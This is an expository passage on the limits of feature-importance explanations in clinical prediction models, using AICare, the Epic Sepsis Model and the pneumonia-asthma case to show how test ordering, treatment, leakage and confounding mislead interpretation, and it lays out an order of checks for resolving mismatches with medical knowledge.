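A laboratory result in a patient's record also shows that somebody decided to order the test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much this decision reveals. They used 272 kinds of laboratory test to predict which of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals would be alive three years later.

Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am were less likely to survive (85.4 per cent) than patients whose count at 4 pm was abnormally low (93.0 per cent) or abnormally high (91.4 per cent). Doctors mostly see very sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at 4 am was a worse sign than an abnormal result.

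The interval between tests had an even larger effect. Patients who had a normal count less than a day after their previous test had a survival rate of 78.9 per cent. Among patients who had gone at least a year without a test, the rate was 97.4 per cent for those with a low count and 95.3 per cent for those with a high one. Early-morning tests were more common in hospital inpatients, which explained part of the difference between hours of the day, but the difference remained after controlling for the setting.

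Whether a test was ordered at all was associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests. Agniel and colleagues could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival better for 118 of them. They used simple models with one kind of test each, plus age, sex and race, so these numbers do not apply to a network that combines many tests. Such a network could still use the white blood cell series mainly as a record of how worried the doctors were. The importance of that series would then appear under "white blood cell count", which any reviewer would accept as a marker of illness.

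This is less likely in AICare's 2023 data, because most patients came for routine visits every two or three months. The 2026 version takes the time between visits into account, so a gap of a week counts differently from a gap of a year. That is sensible, but if worried clinicians ask patients to come back sooner, a short gap is a sign of their concern. The network could use this sign even if no feature in the list is called "time since last visit".

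Using such information is sometimes reasonable. Agniel and colleagues suggest modelling it explicitly, since clinicians' decisions reveal a lot about a patient's health. It becomes a problem when a model is used somewhere clinicians have different habits. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, a study of models that use the pattern of missing tests, recommends checking them in other countries because practices vary.

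Researchers can measure how much a model relies on ordering patterns by training a second model on the dates and types of tests without their results. If the second model predicts nearly as well as the first, the test results add little. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* includes control analyses with a similar purpose, because sicker patients had more tests and doctors often ordered tests when they already suspected a complication.

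### Treatment hidden in the record

Clinicians act on what they see, and their actions change both the record and the outcome. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models for predicting pneumonia deaths that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. Patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

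A reviewer who saw the direction of the effect would notice something wrong, but an attention weight has no direction, and a large weight on asthma in a pneumonia model looks reasonable. Because the outcome was death, the models had none of the label circularity that Schamoni and colleagues describe, but independent labels do not protect a model against the effects of treatment.

Treatment data can also cause leakage, which means that the inputs contain information about the outcome that users will not have when they need the prediction. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined the Epic Sepsis Model, which a major supplier of hospital record systems had built into its software. When they excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to about the level of guessing, so much of the model's apparent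 predictive ability came from what clinicians already suspected. Comparing the inputs with medical knowledge would not reveal this leakage, because blood cultures and antibiotics are associated with sepsis.

AICare's inputs do not include medication, which Ma and colleagues hope to add later. A patient with a haemoglobin of 114 g/L may make enough red blood cells naturally or may need a high dose of an anaemia drug to reach that level. These two kinds of patient may have quite different risks, but the weight on haemoglobin cannot distinguish them.

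### Other hospitals and subgroups

The Epic Sepsis Model also performed poorly in a new setting. Its developer had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on more than 38,000 admissions at Michigan's university hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. It missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis while issuing alerts for 18 per cent of admissions. The model used vital signs, laboratory results and other inputs that clinicians would expect, so a comparison with the literature would probably not have revealed the problem.

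Averages over all patients can hide poor performance in subgroups. The diabetes model passed Pall and colleagues' check of all eight features but was much weaker in people aged 60 and over. AICare did little better than chance for deaths from cerebrovascular disease.

Zhu and colleagues' study of AICare suggests that people may trust a model without knowing how accurate it is. The system's nephrology model had an AUROC of 0.898 in cross-validation, but only 0.643 on the ten cases shown to participants at one of the hospitals. Three of those patients died and seven survived, so the model ranked 13.5 of the 21 death-survivor pairs correctly, counting a tie as half. The researchers had deliberately included cases the model got wrong, so 0.643 is not an estimate of its usual performance. Still, participants at this hospital gave the system an average trust score of 5.54 out of 7, the highest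 of the three departments. Each of them saw AICare's output for only five of the cases and did not learn what had happened to the patients, so they had little chance to judge its accuracy.

### Why a marker need not be a target

Even if a model predicts well everywhere, doctors cannot infer from it which measurements to change. Ma and colleagues recommend raising albumin above 32 g/L, creatinine above 900 μmol/L, urea above 20 mmol/L and phosphorus above 1.5 mmol/L in most patients on peritoneal dialysis. They are cautious about using the findings in practice, but in their conclusion they call the recommendations "instrumental" in helping clinicians plan individual treatment.

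Predicting death from creatinine involves comparing patients with different creatinine levels, whereas a treatment decision requires comparing what would happen to the same patient with and without the treatment. In the notation of causal inference, the prediction concerns P(death | creatinine = x) and the treatment decision concerns P(death | do(creatinine = x)), where "do" means that an intervention sets creatinine to x.

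Suppose that half of a group of patients are frail. Thirty per cent of the frail patients and 10 per cent of the others die within a year, regardless of their creatinine level. Frail patients have less muscle, so 80 per cent of them have low creatinine, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The death rate is then 26 per cent among patients with low creatinine (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10) and 14 per cent among the rest. Creatinine would be a valid predictor for a model to use, and dozens of published studies could confirm the association, but raising creatinine without making anyone less frail would not prevent any deaths.

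Albumin has a similar problem. Ma and colleagues cite a 2009 study that, according to its title, found the link between albumin and death in dialysis patients to be "partly explained by inflammation, and not by malnutrition". Treating the inflammation might help such a patient and also raise albumin, whereas an albumin infusion would raise albumin without reducing the inflammation.

The advice on urea and phosphorus could do direct harm. As with creatinine, the easiest way to raise urea is to dialyse less. Patients who eat well also tend to have more urea, which may be why low values accompany a higher risk. Phosphorus above 1.5 mmol/L is above the reference range, and nephrologists usually try to lower high levels because they are linked to bone disease and hardened arteries. The evidence in AICare's data is also weak. Mean phosphorus was 1.55 mmol/L at high-risk visits and 1.61 at low-risk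 visits, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation.

### The haemoglobin trials

Nephrologists have tested this kind of reasoning on haemoglobin. Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, and patients with low haemoglobin die sooner. Drugs that replace the hormone can bring haemoglobin back to normal, so they seemed likely to help patients live longer.

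The first large trial compared haematocrit targets of 42 per cent and 30 per cent in haemodialysis patients with heart disease. According to HDCN, a nephrology website, patients with lower haematocrit had the highest death rate within each group, as in earlier observational studies, but mortality tended to be higher in the group with the higher target. A model trained on these patients could correctly have given haematocrit a large weight, and the literature would have fully supported it, even though treatment to raise haematocrit did no good.

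Three later trials studied patients with chronic kidney disease who were not on dialysis. Each trial's main outcome combined several events, such as death, heart attack and stroke, though the exact list differed. The hazard ratio compares the rate of these events in the higher-target group with the rate in the other group.

| Trial | Patients | Higher target (g/L) | Comparison (g/L) | Patients with an event | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
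|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOIR | 1,432 | 135 | 113 | 17.5% v 13.5% | 1.34 (1.03–1.74) |
| CREATE | 603 | 130–150 | 105–115 | 19.3% v 15.6% | 1.28 (0.88–1.89) |
| TREAT | 4,038 | about 130 | placebo, with the drug only below 90 | 31.4% v 29.7% | 1.05 (0.94–1.17) |

The CHOIR trial found harm from a higher hemoglobin target. *Correction of anemia with epoetin alfa in chronic kidney disease* reports 125 events with the higher target and 97 with the lower one over a median of 16 months, and no extra gain in quality of life. According to *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression*, some researchers doubted this result because the group with the higher target had worse heart failure and more previous hypertension at the start.

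CREATE was smaller and less conclusive. *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* (2006) reports a hazard ratio of 0.78 but more events with the higher target (58 compared with 47). The ratio must therefore compare the lower target with the higher one, the reverse of what the table shows. NEJM Clinician confirms the direction. Patients with the higher target reported better general health, but more of them needed dialysis (127 compared with 111).

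TREAT, the largest of the three, tested the drug darbepoetin in patients with diabetes. The American College of Cardiology's *Trial to Reduce Cardiovascular Events With Aranesp Therapy* (2010) reports a median haemoglobin of 125 g/L with the drug and 106 with placebo. Fewer patients on the drug needed blood transfusions (14.8 compared with 24.5 per cent), but more had a stroke (5.0 compared with 2.6 per cent). Death rates were similar.

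These results do not prove that AICare's turning point of 114 g/L is dangerous. It is close to the lower targets in CHOIR and CREATE. It falls within the range of 100–120 g/L that UK guidelines adopted after the trials, according to *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13*. The evidence of harm from higher targets is weaker for patients on dialysis. The *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* describes pooled results in which higher targets raised the risk of cardiovascular events by 24 per cent in patients not on dialysis, but made no significant difference to events or deaths in dialysis patients.

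The trials refute the inference from "low haemoglobin predicts death" to "raising haemoglobin prevents death". The cause of the harm in the trials remains uncertain. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) considers high doses of the drugs or of intravenous iron as possible causes, and adds that no trial had linked higher achieved haemoglobin to more deaths within a treatment group. Doctors raise a patient's haemoglobin with a particular drug at a particular dose, so they need evidence about that drug, not just about haemoglobin levels.

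### Evidence for the other claims

To find out whether AICare's predictions hold elsewhere, researchers would have to run the finished network at another hospital without changing its learned parameters, its method for filling gaps in the data or its alarm threshold. They should include every visit at which a clinician might use the model, even those between one and two years before a death, which Ma and colleagues left out. They should report calibration as well as the AUROC.

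Each important subgroup needs the same measures. Suppose the model predicts 20 deaths among patients with diabetes and 30 occur. If the prediction were right, chance would produce 30 or more deaths only about 2 per cent of the time, so the model probably underestimates their risk. AICare's original data include 244 patients with diabetes, of whom 120 died, enough for a first look. Only 11 patients aged 80 or over in the data survived, too few to say much about how well the model distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk patients at that age.

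Testing whether the model helps patients would take a large randomised trial. AICare's cohort had 261 deaths in roughly 2,600 patient-years, or about 10 per 100 patients per year. A trial would need around 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in yearly mortality from 10 to 8 per cent. It would need more if it randomised whole clinics instead of individual patients. Ma and colleagues plan a controlled prospective study at several centres. Smaller trials could measure earlier outcomes, such as hospital admissions, but researchers would have to show that these matter to patients.

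Any recommended target would need a separate trial, because a model could help by prompting doctors to examine high-risk patients sooner even if all its target values were wrong.

### What reporting standards and regulators ask for

Reporting guidelines focus mostly on performance. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, including in important subgroups, and describing the model fully enough for others to evaluate it. CLAIM, a checklist for AI research in medical imaging, does cover explanations, recommending that researchers state which method they used and how they validated it. Reporting only that experts had confirmed the findings would explain very little about that validation.

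The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical ones, to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under the Act, people who oversee these systems should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Clinicians who review a list of importance weights are reviewing that basis only if the weights accurately reflect how the model produces its recommendations.

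Lago and colleagues developed a more specific framework at the US Food and Drug Administration, though it is a research proposal and not official guidance. They suggest that every explanation method come with a card that describes its intended users and task, its assumptions, its known failures and how its developers tested it. The card also reports separate results for consistency, plausibility, fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and usefulness, meaning the effect on users' performance. A card for the 2023 version of AICare would have to state that age has no weight, and a good plausibility score could not make up for a missing fidelity result.

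Consistency should have its own entry because lowering the X-ray dose or rotating the image noticeably changed the mammogram heatmaps, even though the model's accuracy remained stable. The equivalent test for AICare would be to change albumin by about as much as two measurements of the same blood sample might differ, and check whether the weights change.

### False hope and the replies to it

Some researchers would give explanations a much smaller role. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that existing methods cannot reassure anyone about a decision for an individual patient. An explanation shows which information a model used, but people must still judge whether the model had a good reason to use it, and they tend to assume it used the information as they would have. The researchers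 consider thorough internal and external validation a more direct way to establish that a model is safe, though they still see a use for explanations in finding faults during development and in audits.

Validation measures a model's performance across a group. A model with excellent results in 10,000 patients may still be wrong about an unusual one, so a doctor needs some reason to follow or override its prediction. Explanations help with this only if they allow doctors to recognise wrong predictions, and the experiments with faulty models had mixed results. Zhu and colleagues themselves cite research in which lists of important features added to users' mental load without making them better at detecting errors.

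Another reply, cited by Zhu and colleagues, is that clinicians become "liability sinks" if they must answer for mistakes in a system they cannot inspect. This is a good reason to want access to a model's workings, but it is little reason to accept unfaithful weights, which would leave clinicians with the same responsibility and a false impression of having checked.

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin proposed that developers stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead build models that people can read directly. Caruana's team could find the asthma problem because their model displayed the direction and size of each feature's effect. AICare is only partly readable, since its display leaves out the second number that determines each test's contribution. A fully readable model would settle whether its explanations are faithful, but its developers would still have to test it at other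 hospitals.

Both sides value explanations for finding faults, so they agree on more than the title of the 2021 paper suggests. They disagree about whether clinicians should see the explanations while treating patients. A trial could address this by giving some clinicians only a risk score and others the same score with importance weights. It would need to include enough wrong predictions to show which group catches more of them.

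## What disagreement establishes

A mismatch between a model's importance weights and medical knowledge can have five causes. The importance method may not reflect what the model relies on, or the model may have learned a shortcut. The literature or clinician review used for comparison may concern different patients or a different question. The clinicians or the literature may be wrong or incomplete, or the model may have learned a relationship that was not previously known. The weights alone don't show which cause is responsible, so telling them apart requires a further observation.

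### Importance split among ten features

In *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) trained a model made of many small decision trees on data from 1,534 stroke patients at a Japanese hospital. The model used 1,714 features from the day of admission to predict which patients would leave hospital with significant disability, as 262 did. Its AUROC was 0.788.

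A clinician would expect a patient's ability to manage everyday activities on admission to matter a lot. The records contained ten scores for this, and SHAP divided the importance among them, so each one looked fairly minor. Nohara and colleagues then combined the ten without changing the model or its predictions, and the group ranked second, about level with the overall score for stroke severity.

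They measure a feature's importance by the variance of its SHAP values across patients. For two features, A and B:

importance of the pair = importance of A + importance of B + 2 × covariance of their SHAP values

Suppose each of the ten scores has an importance of 0.01, and the SHAP values of any two have a correlation of 0.8. The group's importance is then 10 × 0.01 + 90 × 0.008 = 0.82, which is 82 times that of a single score.

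If grouping related features removes the mismatch without changing the predictions, the problem was in how the method reported importance. Switching methods might not have revealed this. Nohara and colleagues also ranked the features by gain, the total reduction in the model's error from tree splits on each feature. Gain, like SHAP, divides credit among similar features, and 18 of its top 20 features were also in SHAP's top 20. For a network like AICare, the deletion tests described earlier can show whether a feature with a low weight has a large effect on the predictions.

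### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

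The team asked the doctors about the rule at its next meeting, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern arose because these patients usually received intensive care. Caruana's slides for *Transparent ML* (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

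A hypothetical example shows how the doctors and the model could both be right. Suppose that 8 per cent of asthma patients die if they go straight to intensive care and 20 per cent die if they don't. If 95 per cent of them go, their recorded death rate is 8.6 per cent, which is below the 10.9 per cent for all patients in the data. A model that predicts 8.6 per cent matches the records, but a hospital deciding whether to send an asthma patient home needs to know the 20 per cent risk of death without intensive care.

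The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but decided not to use the networks because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model to data from 14,199 of the project's patients. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care.

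If treatment explains such a pattern, it should weaken or reverse among patients who received the same care, or at a hospital that doesn't send asthma patients straight to intensive care. Testing the model on more patients from the original hospitals would not expose the shortcut, because doctors there treated the test patients the same way.

### Creatinine in people whose kidneys have failed

AICare's turning point for creatinine, 900 μmol/L, is almost eight times the upper limit of normal, so someone who knew only the normal range might conclude that the model had the direction backwards. In people with working kidneys, a high value is a bad sign. In *Gradient Boosting on Decision Trees for Mortality Prediction* (Mamprin, Zinger and colleagues, 2020), a study of 270 patients who had received a new heart valve, those who died within a year had a mean creatinine of 122 μmol/L, compared with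 106 for those who survived.

Creatinine comes from muscle, and *Creatinine, cystatin C, muscle mass, and mortality* reports that people with higher creatinine had more muscle even in the general population, where the median creatinine was 71 μmol/L in a Dutch cohort and 80 μmol/L in an American one. In patients whose kidneys have almost stopped working, dialysis clears most of the creatinine, so differences between patients on similar treatment largely reflect how much muscle they have. This is why a low value is a warning sign in these patients.

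Later research on other patients supports this interpretation. In *Changes in pre‐haemodialysis serum creatinine levels over 2 years and long‐term survival*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) followed 10,299 Koreans on haemodialysis. They excluded anyone who had been on dialysis for less than a year, to limit the influence of remaining kidney function. Patients whose creatinine fell by at least 1 mg/dL (88 μmol/L) over two years died at 1.33 times the rate of those with stable levels (95 per cent interval 1.21 to 1.45). Patients whose creatinine rose by that much died at 0.88 times the rate of the stable group. These figures are adjusted for age, other illnesses, dialysis dose and starting creatinine. The three groups did not differ in cardiovascular events, which fits an explanation based on muscle and nutrition better than one based on heart disease.

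Creatinine is therefore a surprising laboratory predictor that a later study confirmed, though it was surprising only relative to the normal range, not to earlier dialysis studies. Kang and colleagues did not test a threshold of 900 μmol/L. Their patients with stable creatinine levels started at an average of 10.0 mg/dL (884 μmol/L), so a value near 900 μmol/L may be typical of people on dialysis.

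Low creatinine can also have a harmless cause in peritoneal dialysis, because some patients' kidneys still clear part of it. *Predictive value of creatinine-cystatin C ratio for mortality and technique failure* studies patients who no longer produce urine, so remaining kidney function is very unlikely to explain low creatinine in them. The ratio helps distinguish this cause from muscle loss because cystatin C was not associated with muscle mass in the general-population study. A patient with low creatinine and high cystatin C has probably lost muscle, whereas low values of both suggest that the kidneys still have some function.

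If a mismatch disappears when researchers compare the model with studies of the same question in similar patients, it came from an unsuitable comparison. The mismatch over the direction of AICare's creatinine finding disappears in this way.

### The dispute over low blood pressure

Blood pressure shows a similar reversal, but its cause is less clear. In the general population, the risk of death rises steadily with systolic pressure, and trials have shown that lowering it saves lives. AICare instead associates low systolic pressure with high risk and gives almost no weight to readings above 130 mm Hg.

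*Blood Pressure Level and Risk of All-Cause Mortality* (Lee, Siami and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 observational studies of peritoneal dialysis patients and found no trials. *Blood Pressure Level and Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Mortality* (2026), by the same team, added results for cardiovascular deaths. The table gives the risk of death relative to patients with systolic pressure between 100 and 140 mm Hg.

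| Systolic pressure at the start | Death from any cause (95% interval) | Cardiovascular death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 mm Hg | 1.76 (1.36–2.29) | 2.41 (1.07–5.44) |
| Above 140 mm Hg | 1.15 (0.99–1.34) | 1.31 (1.13–1.51) |

The review supports AICare on low pressure. It doesn't support the idea that high pressure is irrelevant, particularly for cardiovascular deaths.

One explanation for the danger of low pressure is reverse causation, in which approaching death lowers the pressure. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which systolic pressure began to fall about two years before death. In that study, patients with high pressure at the start of dialysis had a higher crude death rate, but when the researchers used each patient's changing pressure instead, low values also appeared dangerous. Because of this problem, Lee and colleagues excluded studies that used changing readings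 from their pooled results. AICare also uses changing readings. This is reasonable for a warning system, but it makes the model's curve a poor guide to the pressure a patient should aim for.

The length of follow-up also matters. In a British study of 2,770 patients, higher blood pressure was associated with fewer deaths in the first year of dialysis but more deaths after five years. Ma and colleagues cite this study to support AICare's findings on diastolic pressure, but mention only the first-year result.

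Another explanation is that clinic readings poorly reflect a patient's usual blood pressure. Georgianos, Vaios and colleagues (2021), in *The Relation of Clinic and Ambulatory BP*, measured 108 Greek patients both in the clinic and with a portable monitor worn for 24 hours. After adjustment for other risk factors, the rate of heart attack, stroke or death was 2.45 times as high in the quarter of patients with the highest 24-hour systolic pressure as in the quarter with the lowest. The researchers found no such increase for clinic readings.

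The results from the two methods differ less than they seem to. Before adjustment, the ratio for the highest quarter was 2.24 (1.10 to 4.55) with the monitor and 1.75 (0.85 to 3.60) in the clinic, and the intervals largely overlap. Heart disease was also most common in the quarter with the lowest 24-hour pressure, which is consistent with illness lowering blood pressure.

If reverse causation is responsible, the risk linked to low blood pressure should shrink when researchers exclude deaths in the first year or two after a reading. If measurement is responsible, the risk should shrink when they replace clinic readings with 24-hour ones in a much larger study. Both may contribute, and Lee and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the exact reason was still unknown.

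### When the standard itself is weak

The International Society for Peritoneal Dialysis recommends keeping diastolic pressure below 90 mm Hg. AICare's risk estimate falls as diastolic pressure rises from 70 to 120 mm Hg, so a nephrologist who follows the guideline would object to how the model handles a reading of 100. However, according to Lee and colleagues, the recommendation rests on very low-quality evidence. They found no evidence to support it, since patients above 90 mm Hg had 0.92 times the risk of patients at or below that level.

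This doesn't show that AICare is right. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.53 to 1.57, so the effect could be anything from a large benefit to a large harm. The biggest study in the review, the Chinese one that Ma and colleagues cite for diastolic pressure, found a death rate 16 per cent higher above 85 mm Hg than between 68 and 85. The review therefore doesn't confirm that higher pressure is better, as the model implies, and the guideline's target is just as uncertain. To show that the guideline was wrong, researchers would need a study that found no harm and was precise enough to have detected the harm the guideline assumes.

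The available data can sometimes settle a disagreement with experts. Medical experts on the pneumonia project had divided each continuous measurement into ranges they considered clinically meaningful, such as ages 64 to 68 and 69 to 72. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUROC on the test patients fell by about 0.01, a small loss that shows the ranges discarded some useful information.

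### The albumin-globulin ratio

The stroke model also produced a possible discovery. Clinicians expected most of its top 20 features, such as stroke severity and D-dimer, a protein fragment that indicates a recent blood clot. The exception was the ratio of albumin to globulin, the other main group of proteins in blood. Nohara and colleagues rank it sixth in one passage and eighth in another. Patients with a ratio above about 1.5 had 0.74 times the predicted odds of a poor outcome.

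Albumin was also a separate feature, with low importance. Nohara and colleagues concluded that albumin was unlikely to be the only cause, and that globulin or an interaction might be involved. But a model that contains both albumin and a ratio calculated from it can get most of the information from the ratio, leaving albumin with little importance. They could check this by retraining the model without the ratio. If albumin then became as important as the ratio had been and accuracy stayed the same, the discovery would mostly be a known marker in another form. *Early Fibrinogen‐to‐Albumin Ratio and Poor Functional Outcome After Acute Ischemic Stroke* cites several studies that link low albumin to poor recovery.

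The ratio overlapped with D-dimer. Few patients with a high ratio had high D-dimer, so part of the ratio's apparent effect may be due to clotting.

Studies of other patients give partial support. *Clinical significance of albumin to globulin ratio among patients with stroke-associated pneumonia* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 897 stroke patients who developed pneumonia with 4,276 who did not, and found a lower ratio in those with pneumonia. Pneumonia can delay recovery, so it is a plausible way for a low ratio to lead to a poor outcome.

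A smaller study, *Predictive Value of Globulin to Prealbumin Ratio for 3-Month Functional Outcomes*, examined 234 patients who had received clot-dissolving treatment. Those with poor outcomes had more globulin relative to albumin, as the stroke model would predict. After adjustment for other factors, though, the study reports only the ratio of globulin to prealbumin, a different protein, as an independent predictor. The study is too small to refute the original finding, but it does not confirm that the albumin-globulin ratio adds anything to what doctors already measure.

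A finding is new if it passes the checks for the other four sources and then appears, in the same direction, in patients whose data were not used to find it. The albumin-globulin ratio has not yet passed all of these checks.

### An order of investigation

It makes sense to begin with the cheapest checks, which can make the expensive ones unnecessary.

1. **Repeat the measurement.** Apply another importance method to the same model, group related features, and retrain the model several times. Caruana and colleagues suggest retraining on other samples to investigate a sudden jump in predicted risk at age 86. A jump that came and went would probably be an accident of training. If it persisted, it might reflect a change in how doctors treat people over 85.

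2. **Inspect the data.** Look at units, codes, missing values and treatment. The pneumonia model's curve for heart rate looked odd because it did not distinguish between rates from 40 to 120 beats per minute. It turned out that the data contained no such values. For 91 per cent of patients the heart rate was recorded as 0, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it.

3. **Compare the right population.** Look for studies of patients with the same disease, treatment and follow-up period. This step resolves the direction of the creatinine finding, whereas for blood pressure it reveals a real dispute.

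4. **Seek independent data.** Before looking at new patients, write down the expected direction and the known risk factors to adjust for. A surprising predictor should still add information after that adjustment.

5. **Experiment.** As with haemoglobin, only a trial can show whether changing the measurement helps patients. Even for haemodialysis, *Diagnosis and treatment of hypertension in dialysis patients* found only one relevant trial of blood pressure targets, a pilot with 126 patients. It achieved a difference of 12.9 mm Hg between the groups, but the change in heart muscle mass after a year did not differ significantly. A trial of that size cannot show which target saves more lives.

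The heart-valve study shows why the data are worth inspecting even when experts accept a feature. Mamprin and colleagues list smoking among the most important predictors and explain that smokers are less likely to survive. In their table, however, smoking rates were the same among patients who died and those who survived, with 8 per cent current smokers and 25 per cent former smokers among patients whose status was known. Smoking status was missing for 60 per cent of those who died and 25 per cent of survivors. Their method treats a missing answer as a separate category, so the model may have learned that patients with incomplete records were more likely to die. Mamprin and colleagues warn that missing values can move a feature up or down the ranking.

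### Removing features that experts dislike

Deleting the asthma feature after experts object to it would be better than doing nothing, but it might not work in a neural network. The pneumonia records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which the network could use to identify many asthma patients indirectly. The network would then still use the shortcut, and reviewers would no longer have a weight for asthma that could reveal it.

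In the additive model, Caruana and colleagues can set the asthma curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but neither change shows how large the risk would be without intensive care. The records contain little information about that, and Caruana notes that collecting it by withholding treatment would be unethical. Testing the edited model on past patients cannot measure that risk either. Its accuracy would probably fall slightly, because the asthma patients in the test data also received intensive care and mostly survived.

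Deleting a feature can also remove a valid warning. If a reviewer who trusted the normal range had removed creatinine from AICare, the model would no longer have had that sign of muscle loss.

In the heart-valve study, Mamprin and colleagues trained their final model only on informative features that cardiologists had confirmed. They discarded gender, previous heart attacks and a measure of kidney function, among others, to get the best results on their data, and acknowledged that the model might generalise less well as a result. With only 30 deaths in the data, they had good reason to use fewer features. But they chose the features using all 270 patients, including those they later tested the model on, so the AUROC of 0.83 is probably too high.

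A safer approach is to keep the versions of the model with and without the disputed feature and compare them on new patients, including the groups that the feature concerns. The published description should list every removed feature and why it was removed, so that others can reconsider the decision.

### Explaining every mismatch away

The opposite mistake is to keep a surprising feature because someone can think of a reason for it. Mamprin and colleagues' model ranked the month in which a patient recovered from the procedure among its most important features. They explain that some heart complications depend on temperature and that seasonal diseases affect survival.

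Their monthly figures fit this explanation poorly. Of the patients who recovered in July, 5 of 16 died within a year, compared with only 1 of 16 for August and 7 of 27 for September. For December to February, it was 9 of 75, or 12 per cent, close to the overall rate of 11 per cent. A chi-squared test on the twelve months gives a p-value of about 0.05, which is weak evidence for one feature among dozens. The same explanation would have seemed even more plausible if deaths had peaked in winter.

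Ma and colleagues also offer explanations that they do not test. They suggest that white blood cell count shows no pattern because it may not matter much for predicting death or because AICare may not have learned to use it. Only the second explanation would mean that the model is at fault. The average counts at high-risk and low-risk visits differ by only about a sixth of a standard deviation, which slightly favours the first. A better test would be to add white blood cell count to a simple regression with the other features and check whether it improves predictions for new patients.

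An explanation deserves more credit if it predicts something researchers have not yet checked. If the explanation for asthma also applies to chronic lung disease and chest pain, patients with those conditions should also have reached intensive care sooner than others. If the admission records showed no difference, Caruana and colleagues would need another explanation. Until someone checks, researchers should report the mismatch as unexplained.
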